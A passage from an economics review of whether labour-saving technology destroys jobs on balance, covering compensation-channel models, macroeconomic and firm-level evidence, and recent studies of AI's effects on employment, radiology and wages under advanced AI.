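Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin (1986) used tables of what each American industry buys from every other to simulate four speeds of automation. Employment grew in all four scenarios, but more slowly when automation was faster. They fixed future demand, so cheaper goods could not lead anyone to buy more. A model that omits this effect of lower prices tends to overstate the harm automation does to employment.

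J. D. Whitley and R. A. Wilson included the compensation channels in their model of the British economy. Their 1982 forecast for 1990 was that new jobs would more than make up for those lost, with lower prices providing over half of the compensation. In 1987 they extended the model to office automation and the public sector, covering 1985 to 1995. This time the channels replaced 280,000 of the lost jobs but not the other 288,000, so compensation was only about half complete.

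Two West German studies also reached pessimistic conclusions. Peter Kalmbach and Heinz Kurz (1990) simulated the spread of microelectronics and found that compensation was incomplete. Frieder Meyer-Krahmer (1992) estimated the effects of research spending in 51 industries during the 1980s and found that technical progress saved labour overall. Research that firms bought from others reduced employment in textiles, clothing and electronic equipment, while firms' own research raised demand for labour in chemicals and computers.

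### Vivarelli's model of Italy and the United States

Vivarelli's 1995 model is the most direct test of the compensation theory as a whole. It covers Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. Separate parts of the model represent the jobs that process innovation removes at a given level of output, the compensation channels and the obstacles to them, and the jobs that new products create.

The model has to estimate these relationships together because each affects the others. Lower costs reduce prices, lower prices raise sales, higher sales raise employment, and employment affects wages, which are themselves a cost. Vivarelli used a method called three-stage least squares:

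1. Predict each variable that the model is supposed to explain, such as prices or wages, from outside influences only.
2. Estimate each equation with those predictions in place of the actual values, so that an effect running backwards does not pass for a cause.
3. Estimate all the equations again as a group, using the fact that an event such as an oil shock pushes several of them off course in the same year.

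Lower prices were the most effective way of offsetting job losses in both the United States and Italy. The American economy produced more new products, and technical change there was associated with higher employment. In Italy, process innovation dominated, and the offsets together did not make up for the jobs it removed.

Roberto Simonetti, Karl Taylor and Vivarelli (2000) applied the same model to France and Japan as well as Italy and the United States, and found that new products clearly created jobs only in the United States. Lower prices were again one of the two strongest channels. The other was higher incomes, especially in the European countries until the mid-1980s. Vivarelli's explanation is that post-war unions secured a large part of the productivity gains as higher pay, which workers spent on mass-produced goods, and that this arrangement later broke down. Lower wages mattered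 in the United States, which had a flexible labour market.

These results are useful mainly as evidence that the outcome can differ between countries at a similar level of technology. They are much weaker as measurements, because the earlier study estimated a whole system of relationships from only 29 years of data for each country, and nobody has a good national measure of process or product innovation. The ranking of the channels is also uncertain. Peter Sinclair (1981), using another model and American data, found strong support for the wage channel and none for the price channel.

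British studies from the same period were more optimistic. Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell (1985) estimated how demand for labour responds when pay falls relative to productivity. They found an elasticity of 0.9, which they considered high enough to rule out technology as a cause of British unemployment. Nickell and Paul Kong (1989) found that in seven of nine British industries, demand was elastic enough for technical change to raise employment. But they assumed that firms passed on all their savings to customers, one of the conditions most in doubt.

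Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz note that very few studies of this kind exist. They say most researchers moved on to studying firms and industries partly because so many interacting channels are hard to interpret.

Other economists compared economic growth with job growth. Samanta Padalino and Vivarelli (1997) looked at the seven largest rich economies from 1960 to 1994 and found that growth created many jobs in North America but only a moderate number in Europe. Paolo Pini and Paolo Piacentini reported that in the 1990s employment and output moved in opposite directions in Italy, Germany, Britain and Sweden. But Andrea Boltho and Andrew Glyn (1995) found that growth and employment still rose together in the OECD countries in the early 1990s. None of these comparisons tests compensation directly, because growth can create few jobs either when machines replace workers or when workers are scarce.

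### Higher unemployment that fades

Later researchers asked the narrower question of what happens to work in the years after technology improves. In *Technological Unemployment in Industrial Countries*, Feldmann (2013) examined 21 countries from 1985 to 2009. He measured technical change by the number of triadic patents (inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States) per inhabitant. More patents led to substantially higher unemployment for three years, but he found no long-term effect.

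This fits the idea that machines remove jobs before other channels replace them, and the result held under many variations in the method. But patents show where inventors work, and a country can automate its factories with machines invented abroad. The effect could also fade because people stop looking for work.

Macroeconomists have argued over a similar question since Jordi Galí published an article on technology and employment in 1999. In most theories of the business cycle at the time, better technology made people work more because it raised the reward for working. Galí tested this with data on productivity and employment in the seven largest rich economies. He assumed that only technology can change productivity permanently, while other events, such as a cut in interest rates, affect it temporarily. This let him separate the fluctuations caused by technology in each country from the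 rest. In most of the countries, employment fell persistently after technology improved.

One explanation is that the price channel works with a delay because firms are slow to change their prices. If output per hour rises by 2 percent but sales grow by only 1 percent in the first year, firms need about 1 percent fewer hours. Once prices have fallen and sales have grown by a total of 2 percent, hours return to their original level.

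Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson replied in 2003 that Galí's result depended on his use of the change in hours from one quarter to the next. When they used the level of hours per person instead, better technology raised hours. The choice matters because hours per person drift slowly for reasons such as the baby boom and women's entry into paid work, and in a statistical model that drift can look like a response to technology. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey later adjusted the American figures for changes in the age of the population and in public employment, and found that better technology reduced hours at first, as Galí had said.

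Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball (2006) avoided this problem by measuring technology directly. They took ordinary productivity figures and removed the effects of firms working their equipment and staff harder in good times. When technology improved in the United States, hours and investment fell sharply while output hardly changed. After several years, hours returned to normal and output rose strongly. On balance, the evidence suggests that the fall in hours worked in post-war America was temporary, with timing close to Feldmann's three years.

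The pattern may not be universal. Michelle Alexopoulos and Jon Cohen (2016) studied the first half of the twentieth century and found that new technology raised American productivity and lowered unemployment. These studies also group all lasting improvements together, whether a robot replaces a welder or a new material makes a better tyre, so they do not isolate the labour-saving kind that the compensation theory is about.

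### The economy without the technology

Employment figures alone can't show whether compensation was complete, because that depends on how many people would have had jobs without the innovation, which nobody can observe. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's working-age population had jobs in 1960 and 72 percent have them now. If the share would have reached 75 percent without labour-saving machines, because more women wanted paid work, compensation was incomplete even though employment rose. If it would have dropped to 68 percent because of high taxes and tight monetary policy, technology created jobs on balance.

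Many things besides technology affected employment in these six countries. European central banks kept interest rates high in the 1980s and early 1990s to bring down inflation. Chinese imports badly hurt some manufacturing regions after 2000. Germany cut benefits for the long-term unemployed in the mid-2000s, shortly before its unemployment began a long fall. Governments also raised retirement ages after decades of encouraging people to stop work early.

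Comparing countries helps separate some of these causes. The United States and Germany used much the same technology in the 1990s, but German unemployment was twice the American rate in 1999, so technology alone cannot explain the gap. Such a comparison cannot reveal an effect that technology had on both countries, just as comparing regions misses any effect that robots have on every region.

It is also hard to say what the economy would have been like without the technology. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu (2005) calculated that washing machines, refrigerators and other household appliances could account for more than half of the rise in married American women's employment during the twentieth century. Their model leaves out much else that changed, including contraception and attitudes to working mothers. If they are even partly right, technology increased the number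 of people who wanted jobs as well as removing some jobs, and an economy without household appliances would have had fewer people looking for paid work.

The American employment record limits how large any failure of the offsets could have been. Output per hour in American business has more than tripled since 1960. Had output stayed the same, about two-thirds of working hours would have disappeared, yet a larger share of American adults has a job now than in 1960. Other causes could easily have moved the employment rate by several percentage points, but hardly by enough to hide a failure that large. They could hide a smaller one. If technology had left the employment rate three points lower than it would otherwise be, more than six million Americans would be without work because of it, and we could not tell from the national figures.

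Estimates that assume a baseline give different impressions of the same decades. Autor and Salomons's figures for 1970 to 2007 imply that the offsets created more jobs than machines eliminated, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition shows that automation outpaced the creation of new tasks in the United States after 1987.

### If labour supply decides how many people work

Many economists would say that the number of people who work in the long run depends on how many want to and how well the labour market matches them with employers, rather than on technology, which affects what they earn. Layard, Nickell and Richard Jackman argued in 1991 that unemployment has shown no trend over very long periods in which productivity multiplied, so the level of productivity cannot determine it. Kapeliushnikov goes further and calls technological unemployment a phantom.

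Wages are what bring employment back to its old level in this account. Suppose that automation reduces the number of workers employers want at the old wage by 10 percent, and that a 1 percent wage cut leads employers to hire 1 percent more people. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of people willing to work falls when pay falls by 1 percent:

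| Elasticity of labour supply | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | none |
| 0.5 | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| 2 | −3.3% | −6.7% |

The first row matches the outcome on Wicksell's estates, where everyone had work at 10 percent less pay. In practice technology also raises output, which pushes wages up, and average real pay in all six countries is far higher than in 1960. But the table is quite realistic for particular groups. Chinhui Juhn showed in 1992 that American men with little education left the labour force as their real wages fell, which suggests that their willingness to work responds to pay.

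Long-run unemployment figures strongly support this view, but the supply of labour depends partly on demand. A 55-year-old machinist who cannot find another job may retire early or claim disability benefits, and then appears in the figures as someone who does not want work. David Autor and Mark Duggan (2003) found that after 1984, when disability benefits became easier to obtain and relatively more generous, displaced Americans who had not finished high school became twice as likely to leave the labour force. They estimated that this lowered measured unemployment by half a percentage point. Low unemployment can therefore coexist with a lasting loss of work, and the rising number of prime-age men without jobs suggests that this happened in the United States.

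### What the reviews conclude

Kerstin Hötte, Melline Somers and Angelos Theodorakopoulos (2023) carried out the broadest systematic review of this literature. They sorted more than a hundred studies by the kind of technology examined, such as robots, information technology, innovation in general or overall productivity. They concluded that most kinds of technology appeared to create more jobs than they displaced. They saw no empirical basis so far for fears of widespread technological unemployment, although low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers lost out.

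The review covers many countries and methods, but it shares the biases of the studies it includes. Many of them follow individual firms, and innovative firms often grow at the expense of competitors outside the sample. Others compare regions and leave out national effects. Even a large number of such results cannot replace estimates for the whole economy, and there are few of those. The review is therefore good evidence that compensation is common and often large, but weaker evidence that it has been complete.

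Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. They found that researchers had been more likely to publish estimates that showed job losses. After they corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero. An average near zero can include large losses in some places, such as the American regions with the most robots.

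Reviews by economists who work directly with the compensation theory are more cautious. In *Innovation and the labor market*, Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues weigh the labour-saving effect of new processes against the compensation channels and the jobs from new products, and ask whether technology on balance helps or threatens labour. Vivarelli co-wrote this review, so it is not independent of his other two. In the more recent of those two, he and Arenas Díaz report that most newer studies find a positive link between innovation and jobs, especially for research spending, new products and high-technology firms, but they still think nobody can take full compensation for granted.

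## Artificial intelligence and the limits of compensation

The employment record since 1960 reflects machines that could each do a narrow range of tasks. A robot that welded car bodies could not keep accounts or sell cars, so people could move to other work. Artificial intelligence can do a much wider range of tasks, and it may learn new kinds of work as fast as people invent them. If it does, it would undermine the compensation theory in a way that earlier machines did not, but its effect on total employment has so far been small.

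### Employment by late 2026

The Budget Lab, a research group at Yale University, regularly checks whether AI has affected the American labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations were not clearly linked to AI's arrival either. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains the reasoning behind the lab's first analysis, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk.

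This test can miss changes within an occupation. If law firms hire fewer junior lawyers but their senior lawyers retire later, the number of lawyers stays the same. The wider economy shows no sign of collapse, though. Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* that US labour market data looked stronger in late October than two or three months before.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, matched large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official data on earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after chatbots arrived, earnings and recorded hours had not changed measurably for workers or workplaces, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Large language models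 small labor market effects*, also found no measurable change for heavy users or early-career jobs. The results extend only to about the end of 2024, when AI systems were much weaker.

In a Bank for International Settlements study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) examine more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent and did not reduce firms' employment. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster, so the researchers used adoption by similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. This method could still mislead if the industries that adopted AI fastest were booming in both regions.

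A firm that produces 4 percent more per worker and keeps all its workers has to sell about 4 percent more. The extra sales could come from compensation through lower prices or better products, or from business stealing. The productivity gains were mostly in medium and large firms, which may have taken customers from small ones. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gains to more capital per worker and say the longer-term effects are uncertain.

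### Entry-level hiring

The clearest sign of trouble is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate, and divided them into five groups. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, their figures give these numbers:

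| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All workers aged 22–25 | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 percent, there would be 63 young people in them instead of 51. This shortfall of 19 percent is up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent.

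The 19 percent figure is a difference between groups, so it probably overstates the number of jobs lost. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a laboratory technician reduces the exposed group by one and may add one to the less exposed group. The loss for the whole age group is much smaller because many young people took less exposed jobs.

Firms cut back mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly responded, so lower wages have had little chance to bring the jobs back.

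The gap also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, by whether the AI did a task for the user (automated use) or helped the user do it. Where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Where AI mostly helped, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly more. This pattern is better evidence than the overall gap that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

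Three doubts remain. First, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percent after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. In a second sample, it falls from 19 to 6 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The gap may therefore reflect a weaker market for graduates, although AI could have caused that weakness. Second, the occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Third, the main sample follows only firms that existed throughout, so it leaves out start-ups, where many of the replacement jobs might appear.

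Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job adverts in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and at about the time interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it is almost unchanged when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They still call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

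Two studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

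Both findings can be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but does not add to unemployment. The Census paper also concentrates on the most exposed subjects, while a national average includes graduates in nursing or engineering, who would dilute any effect. The household survey is also small and could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

### Three explanations for a small total effect

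Even a large loss of jobs among young workers barely changes total employment. The shortfall in the ADP data is 12 jobs for every 100 people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the workforce in the sample. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs, and fewer if some of the affected workers found other work.

A small net effect on employment does not show how many jobs AI has displaced. Suppose employment is lower by 3 jobs in every 1,000. AI might have removed 5 jobs and created 2, which would mean little displacement. It might have removed 60 and created 57, which would mean compensation is already working on a large scale. Or it might have removed 5 and created 2 so far, with another 55 to be lost when firms reorganise.

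The Danish results are evidence, at least up to 2024, against the idea that AI displaced many workers and new jobs hid the losses. If many AI users had lost work while other people gained it, hours and earnings should have fallen among users or at their workplaces. In the United States, the hiring pattern is consistent with delayed job losses. A firm that needs fewer people can wait for staff to leave, so a fall in demand for labour affects applicants years before it affects experienced staff. Job gains may be delayed too, since Esposito and Zhang argue that new jobs reach the payroll slowly.

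New occupations are hard to count because studies of exposure start from lists of existing jobs, which cannot include occupations that AI has created since. The Danish evidence suggests that new work is appearing within existing jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports new responsibilities for producing content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. Workers who started using chatbots also tended to move to better-paid occupations, but too few did so to change average earnings.

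### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon do the work better. The United States now has more than 700 approved AI models for radiology and a shortage of radiologists. The Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025 and that radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015.

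One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and carrying out procedures. A reader of the article objected that the total included meals and duties that many radiologists don't have, so a typical radiologist may well spend a larger share of their time reading scans.

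Reading scans takes up 36 percent of radiologists' time, so the tasks that AI doesn't automate limit job losses. If AI halved reading time and other duties grew in line with the number of scans, each patient would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time. A hospital could then keep all its radiologists busy by doing 22 percent more scans. Even if AI did all the reading, 56 percent more scans would be enough.

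Demand has grown by that much before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At one Vancouver hospital, this let radiologists read 27 percent more ordinary X-rays and almost twice as many CT scans. Results came back in about half the time, doctors ordered more scans, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, though other improvements in scanning also contributed to that growth. No radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital images.

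In radiology, digital imaging is a better example of compensation than AI, because AI has not yet taken over much of the work. Most of the models described by Works in Progress are designed to detect a single condition, and many perform worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data. A 2024 investigation estimated that fewer than half of radiologists used AI. American regulators also require much stronger evidence for models that work without a doctor, and insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. More capable models could remove the technical barriers, but the legal ones depend on lawmakers, regulators and insurers.

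Without these protections, a company can use AI to do the same amount of work with far fewer people. In *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, Gong, Li and Liu (2026) studied iKang, a Chinese health company that provides annual check-ups, mostly for employers. AI now reads each scan first, and a radiologist at one of 16 regional centres reviews it. By the company's own figures, the number of radiologists fell from 400 to 160 while the volume stayed at about 8 million images a year.

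Each radiologist reads 50,000 images a year instead of 20,000. AI roughly halved reading time, which would have cut the number of radiologists only to about 200 even if reading were their whole job. The rest of the reduction came from moving the work out of the branches. Quicker reading did not bring in more customers, presumably because an employee needs only one check-up a year. The radiologists also had few other duties to fill their time. Those who stayed were generally more experienced, and they received higher pay.

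iKang began testing the system in 2021 and introduced it everywhere only in 2025. A survey of its radiologists in 2023 could have found widespread AI trials and hardly any job losses.

### Tasks that are hard to separate from a job

iKang could send a scan to another city because reading it needed little contact with the patient. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, built a model around this difference. Employers hire people for jobs, which combine several tasks, and the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to take one task out. In a weak bundle, AI does one task on its own and a person does what remains. Employment then falls if customers do not buy much more. In a strong bundle, the same person has to do all the tasks, so AI makes that person better at the job without replacing them. The workers also keep more of the revenue.

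Tasks can be hard to separate because doing one makes a person better at another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half their time writing code and half finding errors in it. Suppose each task takes 20 hours and AI does all the writing. If finding errors in unfamiliar code now takes the programmer 30 hours, AI saves 10 hours instead of 20, and if it takes 40 hours, AI saves no time.

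Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that bundling can preserve a senior job while eliminating the job of the junior worker who used to do the automated task. This matches what happened at iKang and the pattern in American hiring. Losing junior roles could also leave too few people trained for senior jobs, because today's senior staff learned their work in those roles. Bundling no longer protects anyone once AI can do all the bundled tasks.

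### If machines can learn the new tasks too

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, described a system he had built that wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours from a short prompt. He judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. Furman also estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work that roughly 35 council staff did in his time. He thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are harder to automate, EconoTimes reports.

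With abilities this broad, machines could also do the new tasks that might otherwise offset lost jobs. In the example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raised workers' share of income from 60 to 65 percent only because people did them. If machines do the new tasks from the start, the share stays at 60 percent, and further automation of old tasks can only reduce it. New products and lower prices would still increase sales, but machines could supply the extra output and build other machines. Compensation would then depend much more on lower wages and on work that people want other people to do.

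Daniel Susskind's *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017) distinguishes equipment that makes workers more productive from equipment that replaces them, and assumes that the second kind can do ever more types of task. As owners accumulate it, workers have an advantage in fewer and fewer tasks. In the model, wages fall to zero in the long run, a result Susskind describes as technological unemployment. The conclusion depends on there being no lasting limit on which tasks machines can take over or on how much of the second kind of equipment owners can accumulate.

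In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model wages during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, machines take over simple tasks first and more complex ones later. If people can do tasks of unlimited complexity, and automation is slow enough, they always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks without enough new capital to work productively.

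Nobody knows whether human abilities have such a limit. People have long kept finding new work that the machines of their time could not do, but this is weak evidence that they would continue to do so if machines could learn as generally as people do.

### Wages that depend on the price of computing power

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of new tasks with Acemoglu, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that AGI exists and asks what people would earn. His two main assumptions are that machines with enough computing power can do all valuable work, including physical and social work, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

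He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science are examples. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow even if the amount of that work stays the same. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would limit growth. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only where people do it more cheaply.

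If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (computing power + number of workers × computing power needed to replace each one)

Here A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage is A times the computing power needed to replace that worker. Suppose there are 100 workers, A is 5, and replacing each worker takes 10 units. Everyone earns 50:

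| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while wages stay the same. All 100 people have work in every row, so compensation is complete if measured by the number of jobs. But because the model assumes that everyone keeps working whatever the wage, it cannot show whether full employment would last.

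The effect of better AI on a worker's wage depends on how quickly AI improves at that worker's job compared with everything else. If every task came to need half as much computing power, replacing the worker would take 5 units instead of 10, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 50. If AI improved only at that worker's job, each unit would be worth little more than before, and the wage would fall to about 25.

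Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all. Wages could rise far above that level while machines did most tasks and workers were scarce in the rest, then drop when machines could do those too. His model allows such sudden falls when software progress, rather than a shortage of computing power, determines the pace of automation.

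The proof covers total wages, so surgeons could lose while cleaners gained. It also assumes that no other resource is scarce. If the zone without AI had to compete with data centres for land and energy, its workers might not be able to afford what they used to produce. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, which may be true of energy but seems less likely for land in a particular place.

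### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about AI with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the better producer's time is still limited. Likewise, an AI that spends an hour on one task cannot use that hour for another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin read Restrepo's model as a formal version of this argument.

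Suppose an hour of computing can produce either ten reports or two lessons, while a person can produce one report or one lesson in an hour. The AI is better at both, but a person who teaches a lesson frees half an hour of computing, enough for five reports, while a person who writes a report frees only six minutes. It therefore makes sense for people to teach, however capable the AI is.

The principle shows that people can still do something useful, but it says nothing about whether they can live on the pay. Nobody will pay a teacher more than the half-hour of computing that could replace the lesson. The next table shows how this limit changes if computing becomes ten times cheaper and a room for the night still costs $20:

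| Price of an hour of computing | Highest pay for an hour's lesson | Reports it buys | Nights in the room it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 5 | 1 |
| $4 | $2 | 5 | 0.1 |

Teachers can buy as many AI-written reports as before, because those have become cheaper too, but only a tenth as much housing. If a person needs at least $100 a day to live, an eight-hour day of teaching pays enough in the first row but not in the second. People still have a comparative advantage in teaching, but they might leave paid work, and employers would have no reason to hire them at a minimum wage of $10. Wicksell's estates had the same problem on a smaller scale, since wages had to fall before everyone could find work.

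Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage also does not guarantee that any task will be left to people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is very large, it produces both goods itself and its costs set their relative prices. AI with enough computing power would be in that position. It would give lessons in addition to its other work, and teachers would compete with it directly.

### Limited computing power and demand for people

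Computing power is still scarce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate from 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By this comparison, the world's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while more than 3 billion people work. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and roughly another thousandfold by 2023. If it kept growing at the 2007–2023 pace, computers would match the brains of all those workers about 25 to 35 years after 2023.

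The computing power needed to imitate a whole brain is a poor basis for forecasting when people would lose their advantage. A computer can already draft a contract in seconds without imitating a whole brain. Some skills may take very little computing power to replace, and others a great deal. Scarce computing power can therefore protect wages for a long time in some occupations and hardly at all in others. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, likewise treat abundant computing power as a central condition of Restrepo's results.

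Another reply is that customers will always want some things from a human, such as care, live music or good table service. Restrepo doubts that this demand would keep wages rising. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on seeing a human. Even where people keep the work, they cannot charge more than the machine would cost. If many displaced workers move into hospitality, pay there could be well below the machine's cost.

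Restrepo's assumption that machines can do all valuable work fails if customers value a service because a human provides it, since no amount of computing power can then replace the worker. Suppose people always spent 20 percent of their income on services that only humans could supply, and those services required only labour. Workers would then receive 20 percent of all income however much computing power grew, and their pay would rise with output. People already pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a computer. It is uncertain how far such preferences extend to medicine, teaching or legal advice, where customers will be able to choose cheaper machine versions.

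### What would distinguish the explanations

Employment totals alone will not settle which explanation of AI's small effect is right. Several other observations would help:

| | Little displacement | Successful compensation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in exposed industries | Grows slowly | Grows quickly | Speeds up later |
| Exposed occupations | Stable | Some shrink while other work grows | Hiring falls first, then experienced staff lose jobs |
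| Young people who miss out on exposed jobs | Gap closes when hiring recovers | Find other work at similar pay | Gap spreads to older ages |
| Jobs in new firms and occupations | Few | Many already | Few at first |

The age pattern is worth watching because people who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 are now mostly in their late twenties. In the main sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, employment among 26- to 30-year-olds has already grown 5 percent less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, though this difference could be due to chance. In their other sample, it has grown 7 percent less. If the gap widens at those ages, delay becomes more likely. If these workers instead catch up in pay and employment elsewhere, that would support compensation.

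To find out whether the theory still holds with AI, researchers would have to track who does new tasks after they appear. Danish employers now assign people to oversee AI and connect it to other systems. If people still do most of that work in ten years, and it employs more of them at good pay, new tasks are offsetting job losses much as they did before. If AI takes over such tasks within a year or two, and new industries spend a growing share of their revenue on computing rather than wages, more new products will no longer mean more demand for workers.
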